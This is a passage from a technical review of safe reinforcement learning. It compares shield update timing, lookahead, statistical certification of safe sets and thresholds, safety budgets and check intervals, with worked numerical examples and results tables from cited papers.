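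An early update can therefore confine the agent to the first passable route it finds. Brorholt and colleagues describe this effect in the aircraft environment, where the shield relied mostly on the fallback rule. The agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it there because the route looked safe compared with places the agent had rarely visited. A later first update would give the agent more time to find a better route, which fits the fall in unsafe episodes from 12.9% to 7.0%. The fallback rule doesn't explain why the agent in the sinkholes did better with frequent updates.

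The table covers only finished policies, so it leaves out any violations that occurred in training while the agent waited for an update.

### Lookahead and unshielded exploration

The shield's lookahead also affects how much of the environment the agent can explore, because a longer lookahead makes the same risk threshold stricter. The threshold in these experiments was a 5% risk over the next h steps. An action that leads to a 0.1% risk per step carries a total risk of 0.6% over six steps but 9.5% over 100, which is above the threshold.

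The lookahead made the largest difference in two of the environments. The cells again show reward and unsafe episodes.

| Lookahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 (default) | 5.12 / 0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent switched to the safe road when the lookahead increased from 75 to 100 steps. Near the gravity well, the agent became more cautious gradually. Updating the default shield four times as often made that agent more cautious than doubling the lookahead did. A designer who updates the shield more often only to keep the model current may therefore make the agent more cautious without intending to.

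In the aircraft environment, episodes last only 20 steps, so a lookahead longer than that has no effect. The changes in the antlion and sinkhole environments were also small.

Brorholt and colleagues tested the confinement loop directly in another experiment. By default, one in twenty of their agent's moves is random and bypasses the shield. They compared this with choosing the random moves only from the permitted actions. Under this restriction, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found a permitted route. In some environments, that route was good enough, and the restriction made no significant difference to the reward. In the antlion and gravity environments, the restriction kept the agent from discovering better routes.

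Unshielded random moves help mainly when a better route is close by. Suppose the agent has four possible actions and needs three particular forbidden moves in a row, while the shield steers it back whenever possible. The agent makes each of these moves with a probability of 0.05/4 = 1.25%, so it makes all three about twice in a million attempts. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that future work favour rarely tried actions over purely random ones. Every unshielded move also carries a risk that the shield can't limit.

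### Certifying a larger safe set on fresh data

Frequent updates can also make a shield too permissive if the program chooses a safe set and tests it on the same data. Suppose 1,000 states each have a 10% risk of a violation, and the agent has visited each of them 20 times. About 122 of them will have a clean record by luck, because 0.9²⁰ is about 12.2%, and a program that adds every state with a clean record to the safe set would add them all. If the agent visited each of these states 20 more times, only about 15 would still have a clean record.

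Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore separate the data that suggest a larger set from the data that certify it. A set counts as safe if, from every state in it, the agent has a way to remain inside for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Their program updates the shield as follows:

1. The agent learns under the current shield, and the program records what happens.
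2. From these records, the program looks for a larger safe set. It starts with every state that the designer allows and repeatedly removes those from which the agent might not be able to stay inside.
3. The program collects fresh data from new starts, which it doesn't use to train the agent or to search for the set.
4. It tests the proposed set once on the fresh data. If every state passes and the set contains the whole current set, the program accepts it and calculates the permitted actions from the fresh data. Otherwise, the old shield stays in place.

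The method works for linear Markov decision processes, in which the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action. Data from one state can therefore reduce uncertainty about another. If the agent has tried one feature 99 times on its own, the uncertainty formula gives 0.1 for that feature, compared with 1 for a feature it has never tried. A state the agent has never visited can thus join the safe set if its features are familiar. If they aren't, the uncertainty stays high, so the agent keeps avoiding the state and collects no data there.

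Separate certification makes updates slower. If training and certification take the same number of steps, half of the agent's experience isn't used for training, unless a second copy of the environment supplies the fresh data for certification. The program also can't update the shield until it has enough data to certify the new set. A large proposed set is harder to certify because one uncertain state is enough to reject it.

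Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for a single certification at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. If the program certifies a new set 20 times, the chances of error add up, as they do in repeated statistical tests. Hashimoto and colleagues also point out that the guarantee doesn't cover repeated updates from one growing dataset without further certification.

### Shields from learned automata

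The shield's default for an untried action determines whether early updates mostly add permissions or mostly add blocks. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual cautious default by allowing untried actions. While the agent trains, their program learns an automaton, a simplified map of situations and the transitions between them. It regularly rebuilds the shield from this map and needs no prior knowledge of the environment.

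To generalise from a few records, the program merges situations that seem alike. The standard learning algorithm, RPNI, merges two situations unless the records contradict the merge. With little data there are few contradictions, so RPNI merges situations that differ and often classifies safe actions as unsafe. For example, a controller might open and close a valve to keep a water tank from overflowing or running dry. If the only record of opening the valve ended in an overflow, the algorithm might treat a nearly empty tank like a full one and block the valve from opening at all.

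Waga and colleagues changed the method so that it merges situations only when a long enough stretch of matching records supports it, and so that the shield permits actions the agent has never tried. In their experiments, the shield significantly reduced unwanted events during training and often led to better final controllers. It took extra computing time, but not a prohibitive amount.

This shield prevents repeated mistakes and mistakes that resemble earlier ones, but it can't prevent an entirely new one. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into a soft wall, but not for an aircraft. *Automata Learning Meets Shielding*, which Tappler and colleagues also published in 2022, takes a similar iterative approach, according to Brorholt and colleagues.

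### Updating too early or too late

An early update is not harmful in itself. CoLSafe updates its known-safe set after every experiment, and because its error limits hold for all experiments at once, frequent updates don't weaken its guarantee. The set never shrinks, and an update based on very little data adds little to it.

Early updates cause problems when the program compares well-known actions with barely known ones, as Brorholt and colleagues' fallback rule does, or when it uses the same data to select and certify a safe set. The agent also has to adapt to each new shield, and updating every 250 episodes gives it a quarter of the default time to do so.

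The benefit of frequent updates shrinks as data accumulate. Margins of error are typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If each episode adds the same number of observations, going from 250 to 500 episodes reduces the margin by 29%, while going from 9,750 to 10,000 reduces it by only 1.3%. For an action that the agent never tries, the margin doesn't shrink, however often the program updates the shield.

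When the model overestimates risk, as in the icy grid, updating it late only prolongs unnecessary blocking. But if the old model underestimates risk, the agent may keep taking a dangerous route until the next update. With a 20% risk of a violation per episode, the agent would commit about 50 violations over 250 episodes and about 400 over 2,000.

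## How can the threshold and the interval be set?

A check can raise a false alarm, or it can miss behaviour that is too risky. If the designer can quantify the harm from each error, the threshold follows from the ratio of the two harms.

### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that the agent's behaviour is too risky. If a false alarm costs F, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If a miss costs M, carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Intervening is cheaper when

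p/(1 − p) > F/M

The left side is the odds that the behaviour is too risky, so the threshold on those odds is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

Ji and Filieri's test calculates these odds. For example, if λ = 0.2, an unnecessary offline phase has a loss of 5, and leaving a risky agent online has a loss of 20, the threshold is 0.25. After 7 violations in 50 episodes, the odds are 0.21 and the agent stays online. After 8, the odds are 0.40 and the agent goes to offline training. There is still a 72% chance that it meets the requirement, but the expected loss is 3.6 with offline training and 5.7 without it. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would be 4 and offline training would start after 13 violations.

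The rule applies to posterior odds, so a designer who uses a Bayes factor has to divide the threshold by the prior odds, which are 4 here.

The loss from a miss also depends on the check interval, because risky behaviour continues at least until the next check. The table uses an assumed loss of 2 units for each further episode of risky behaviour and still uses 5 for a false alarm. It also relies on the assumption that the next check will catch the behaviour.

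| Episodes until the next check | Cost of a miss | Threshold on the odds | Violations in 50 episodes needed to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 8 |

A designer who checks less often should therefore intervene on weaker evidence. If the next check is likely to be just as inconclusive, a miss does more harm than assumed in the table, and the threshold should be even lower.

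The same comparison works for a shield. If the robot in the icy grid loses 1 point of reward by avoiding the edge and 50 by falling, the shield should block any edge move with a risk of falling above 1/50, or 2%.

With correct probabilities and costs, this rule gives the lowest expected cost for each decision, but it doesn't keep the risk below a fixed bound. If the cost assigned to a fall is low enough, the lowest-cost decision is to let the robot fall. The rule is also of little use when people can't agree on the cost of a violation.

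### Choosing a threshold on test data

When the requirement is a fixed risk bound, the designer can try several thresholds and measure the risk of each. Picking the one that looks best favours thresholds that were lucky in the test. For example, if a designer runs 100 episodes with each candidate and accepts any with at most 20 violations, a threshold with a true violation rate of 22% has more than a one-in-three chance of passing.

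Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, survey methods that allow for this luck. Most of them follow a procedure called learn-then-test:

1. The designer lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the test data.
2. For each candidate, the program tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above λ.
3. It keeps the candidates for which the data reject this hypothesis, after correcting for the number of tests.
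4. The designer chooses the most useful of these, such as the one that blocks the fewest actions.

The chosen threshold has a true risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer sets δ. This guarantee doesn't mean that the threshold is the best one or that violations never happen.

Testing more candidates raises the chance of an error, just as repeating a test does, so the simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With λ = 20%, δ = 5% and 100 episodes per candidate, a single candidate passes with up to 13 violations, but with ten candidates, each passes only with 9 or fewer.

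Thresholds have a natural order, which allows a less conservative correction. The program starts with the strictest candidate, moves to looser ones and stops at the first that fails. Each test can then use the full 5%, so 13 violations are acceptable again. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, one unlucky result near the start rules out every looser candidate.

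In an example with a simple classifier, Farzaneh and Simeone set the risk limit to 20% and δ to 10%, then repeated the selection on many random splits of the data. The corrected procedure chose a setting that broke the limit in at most 10% of the repetitions. When they instead picked the setting with the lowest measured risk, it broke the limit more often.

These guarantees assume that the test data resemble later use, which is a problem for an agent that keeps learning. A designer can avoid this by treating an entire training run as one data point. The candidates can then be pairs of a threshold and a check interval, such as the nine that Ji and Filieri tried. To certify that a pair leads to an unacceptable run at most 20% of the time, with δ = 5% shared among nine pairs, the designer needs 24 runs of that pair without a failure. Testing all nine pairs this way takes 216 training runs, which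 is realistic only in a simulator, and the guarantee holds for the real machine only if the simulator is accurate.

### Recalibrating while a language model learns

*Conformal Selective Acting* certifies thresholds while the system is in use, so it needs no separate test phase. The system is a language model that an organisation runs on its own computers and keeps training by reinforcement learning. An automatic verifier marks each answer as right or wrong. In the paper's main example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail the verifier.

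The model generates five answers to each question and takes the majority answer. The more the five agree, the more confident the model is, and the program releases the answer only if this confidence passes a threshold. It considers 15 thresholds and keeps an e-process for each, which is a bet against the hypothesis that the threshold lets through too many errors. If the limit is α and the bet is b, the score changes as follows after each answer:

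- If the threshold would have withheld the answer, the score stays the same.
- If the threshold would have released a correct answer, the program multiplies the score by 1 + bα.
- If the threshold would have released a wrong answer, the program multiplies the score by 1 − b(1 − α).

Once a threshold's score is high enough, the program certifies it. The program uses the most permissive certified threshold for the next answer, or withholds the answer if no threshold is certified. Evidence accumulates even while the program releases nothing, because the verifier also checks withheld answers. The method makes sense only if the verifier's result arrives after the release decision, because otherwise the organisation could withhold every answer that fails.

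The size of the bet depends on how far below the limit the error rate has been so far. Suppose the limit α is 20%, the total error allowance is 5%, and a threshold would release every answer. By the paper's formulas, certification typically takes about 100 answers if none are wrong, 430 if 10% are wrong and 1,770 if 15% are wrong. Halving the distance between the error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A better confidence score therefore helps more than a different betting rule, because it better separates reliable answers from unreliable ones.

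The proof shows that, with high probability, the share of errors among released answers stays at or below α plus a margin at every moment. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers, and it measured 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. The proof assumes that the model changes only between rounds, that less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones, and that certified thresholds don't become much riskier. A variant handles larger changes by discarding its certificates at preset times and starting again.

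The paper tested the method on eight sets of specialist questions, with six error limits per set and ten repetitions per limit. The share of errors stayed within the limit in all 480 streams. The table shows four of the question sets.

| Questions | Wrong answers overall | Error limit | Answers released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
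| MedNLI (clinical inference) | 21.0% | 20% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| CaseHOLD (court rulings) | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

The method is cautious. On MedNLI, the program withheld over 70% of the model's answers, even though the model was wrong only slightly more often than the limit allows.

Five further tests updated the model between rounds. There were no violations in 100 repetitions, and the program released at least half of the answers in each test. But the error limits ranged from 15% to 40%, far above the hospital's 5%. The repetitions also reused 10,300 answers in shuffled order, so they aren't 100 separate training runs.

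The hardest tests used 16 unfavourable orderings of the questions. There were again no violations in 160 streams, but in 9 of the 16 cases the program released nothing, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the method combined safety with continued release in every case. When certification fails, the system stays safe by not answering.

### Loosening a safety budget during training

A designer can also start with a strict limit and relax it as the agent improves. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this with a safety budget, the total cost an agent may incur in an episode. The budget is part of the training objective, so the agent learns to keep within it without a shield to enforce it.

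The agent can see how much of its budget is left. It needs this information where two routes through a hazard cross. Either route may be within the budget, but an agent that switches routes at the crossing will exceed the budget if it takes the half of each that uses more.

The simplest version raises the budget on a fixed schedule, for example from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Its weakness is that the budget rises even if the agent is doing badly. A second version therefore uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard feedback method that also regulates temperatures and motor speeds. After each round of training, the program calculates

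error = scheduled budget − measured cost

change in budget = Kₚ × latest error + Kᵢ × sum of recent errors

where Kₚ and Kᵢ set how strongly the budget reacts. Suppose the scheduled budget is 10, the measured cost is 14 and the recent errors add up to −6. With Kₚ = 0.1 and Kᵢ = 0.05, the budget falls by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A maximum step size prevents one bad round from changing it too much.

A third version uses Q-learning to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. The reward is highest for lowering the budget when costs are well above the current level, and for raising it when costs are well below that level.

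On a simulated pendulum, both feedback versions substantially reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit during training. The controller did better than Q-learning, but it had the advantage of a schedule the designer had prepared. In Safety Gym, the same algorithm earned about as much reward with the fixed schedule as with a constant budget, and its safety costs were generally lower with the schedule.

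None of these versions guarantees safety. The agent still has to discover what is dangerous, so an early burst of violations is unavoidable. A strict initial budget makes the burst smaller, but the task must remain solvable within that budget. Sootla and colleagues also note that training takes more data, because the agent effectively learns a series of safe policies instead of one.

Their controller loosens the limit when measured costs are low, whereas Jansen and colleagues' shield loosens it when the agent stops making progress. Lack of progress may mean that the shield is too strict, but it isn't evidence that a looser one would be safe.

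### Spending a confidence budget on better estimates

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that becomes more permissive only when measurements justify it. An expert writes a model in which some quantities are unknown and proves that the shield is safe for any values within given bounds. During training, the program uses measurements to tighten the bounds.

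For example, suppose a train must stop before a certain point on a track with unknown slopes. It travels at 20 m/s, and its brakes slow it at 1 m/s² on level track. If a downhill slope could cancel up to 0.5 m/s² of that, the shield has to allow 400 m for braking. If measurements show that the slope cancels at most 0.1 m/s², 222 m is enough.

Measurements contain noise, so every new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total allowance for such errors, and each new bound uses up part of it. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the program adds a margin of

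z × σ/√n

to the average of n measurements, where z depends on how much of the allowance it spends. Spending 0.001 gives z = 3.09, and spending only 0.000001 gives z = 4.75. The bound thus uses a thousandth of the allowance but needs a margin only 54% larger. Averaging about 2.4 times as many measurements makes up the difference, so it pays to wait for more data before updating a bound.

On an uneven track, measurements from further away are less useful for estimating the slope under the train. Feng and colleagues compared programs that update the bound at different fixed intervals. Small batches of measurements worked better on irregular tracks with accurate sensors, and large batches worked better on regular tracks with noisy sensors. They also trained an agent to decide when to update, and it did at least as well as the best fixed interval in both settings.

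Two restrictions keep the agent from undermining the statistics. The agent can see which measurements are available but not their values, so it can't pick the favourable ones. The program never uses the same measurement in more than one control step. Once the allowance runs out, the bounds stay fixed and the shield keeps working.

If the model is correct, the probability of any violation during training is at most the total allowance. When each episode takes place in a new environment, the allowance applies to each episode separately, so the total grows with the number of episodes. In most of the experiments, the allowance was one in ten million per episode, so the total risk over 10,000 episodes would be at most 0.1%.

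The table shows the final reward, followed by the average number of crashes during training. The fixed shield is the same shield without the updates.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 / 111 | 5.5 / 0 | 7.0 / 0 |
| Train on varied irregular tracks | 10.0 / 103 | 5.8 / 0 | 9.1 / 0 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 / 326 | −5.0 / 0 | 4.2 / 0 |
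| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 / 987 | 4.5 / 0 | 6.6 / 0 |

The updates recovered between about half and all of the reward lost with the fixed shield. Without them, the robot could not learn to cross the river, because the fixed shield never included the bridge's location. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time.

The expert's work takes the most effort. The four tasks required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. If an assumption in the model were wrong, for example because a slope was steeper than the stated maximum, the guarantee would not hold, however carefully the program handled its measurements.

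### Staying close to a policy with a known risk

If there is no model but there is a policy with a good safety record, the designer can limit how far the agent departs from that policy. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, require that the new policy is never more than a times as likely to choose an action as the old one. (For continuous actions, the limit applies to probability densities.) An episode of T decisions can then be at most aᵀ times as likely as before. This applies to every unsafe episode, so

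risk of the new policy ≤ risk of the old policy × aᵀ

The designer measures the old policy's risk, chooses an acceptable bound λ and solves for a:

a = (λ/risk of the old policy)^(1/T)

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Testing the old policy for about 10,000 episodes gave an upper bound of 0.9% on its risk. With 21 decisions per episode and λ = 10%, the formula gives a = 1.12. With 100 decisions, it would give only 1.024, which leaves almost no room to improve the policy.

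At a = 1.12, the robot reached the goal in 13.7 steps instead of 14.0. At a = 1.25, the bound was about 100% and so guaranteed nothing, while an upper estimate from 1,000 test episodes was only 2.5%. That estimate was no higher at a = 100 for a policy that had trained under the limit, which needed only 12.0 steps. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be very conservative.

The robot made decisions ten times less often than usual, to keep T small. This conflicts with the braking examples, where a longer time between decisions required a larger safety margin. The bound reflects the added risk of a longer decision interval only through the old policy's measured risk, so a designer who changes the interval has to measure that risk again.

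### How long to wait between checks

For tests of overall behaviour, the best interval follows from a comparison of costs. Suppose a check costs c and runs every n episodes. In each episode, there is a small probability r that acceptable behaviour becomes too risky, and each risky episode then costs L until a check catches it. If changes happen at random times, risky behaviour lasts about n/2 episodes on average. The cost per episode is

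c/n + rLn/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/n² + rL/2, is zero, which gives

n = √(2c/(rL))

With c = 4, r = 0.001 and L = 20, the best interval is √400 = 20 episodes.

| Check interval | Cost of checks per episode | Cost of risky behaviour per episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
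| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The total changes little near the minimum, and halving or doubling the best interval raises it by only 25%. Because of the square root, an estimate of r that is four times too high or too low changes the interval by only a factor of two, so a rough estimate is good enough.

The rate of changes for the worse can be hard to estimate, because ruling out a rate above 0.001 per episode takes almost 3,000 episodes without such a change. Using the highest plausible rate shortens the interval and adds some unnecessary checks.

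The formula also assumes that a check never errs. Suppose it detects risky behaviour with probability d each time, independently of earlier checks. Detection then takes 1/d checks on average, and the risky behaviour lasts n(1/d − ½) episodes. If a check also has a false alarm rate f and each false alarm costs F, the average cost of running it rises to about c + fF. The best interval becomes

n = √((c + fF)/(rL(1/d − ½)))

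Missed detections therefore shorten the best interval, and false alarms lengthen it.

The next table compares four checks at their best intervals, with F = 20 and the other costs as before. The last two rows use the error rates calculated earlier for Ji and Filieri's test with λ = 0.2, where an acceptable agent has a violation rate of 15% and a risky one 30%. Each check is assumed to run 50 separate simulated test episodes, at a total cost of 4, so that the results are independent.

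| Check | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Best interval | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 20 | 0.40 |
| Misses half | 0% | 50% | 12 | 0.69 |
| Odds threshold of 1 | 21% | 96% | 28 | 0.60 |
| Odds threshold of 10 | 1.3% | 67% | 15 | 0.58 |

Thresholds of 1 and 10 perform almost equally well when each is used with its best interval. With a threshold of 10, the check runs nearly twice as often but causes about one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, compared with eight for a threshold of 1. A designer who fixes the interval before choosing a threshold could miss such combinations.

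This calculation minimises an average, so it doesn't suit harm that nobody would accept for any benefit. If instead at most a share s of episodes may be risky, a perfect check has to run at least once every 2s/r episodes. For s = 0.5% and r = 0.001, that means every 10 episodes, even though an interval of 20 would give a lower average. For a shield that has to stop a robot before it hits a wall, the braking distance sets the limit and no average applies.

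The rate r will probably also change as an agent learns. If it is 0.016 early in training and 0.00025 later, the best interval for a perfect check grows from 5 episodes to 40. The times when an agent becomes too risky may not be random either. If it updates its policy every 50 episodes and its environment stays the same, it can become riskier only at an update. At the original rate, each update then has about a 5% chance of making the agent too risky. A perfect check right after the update costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 × 20 = 50. A second perfect check before the next update would find nothing new.
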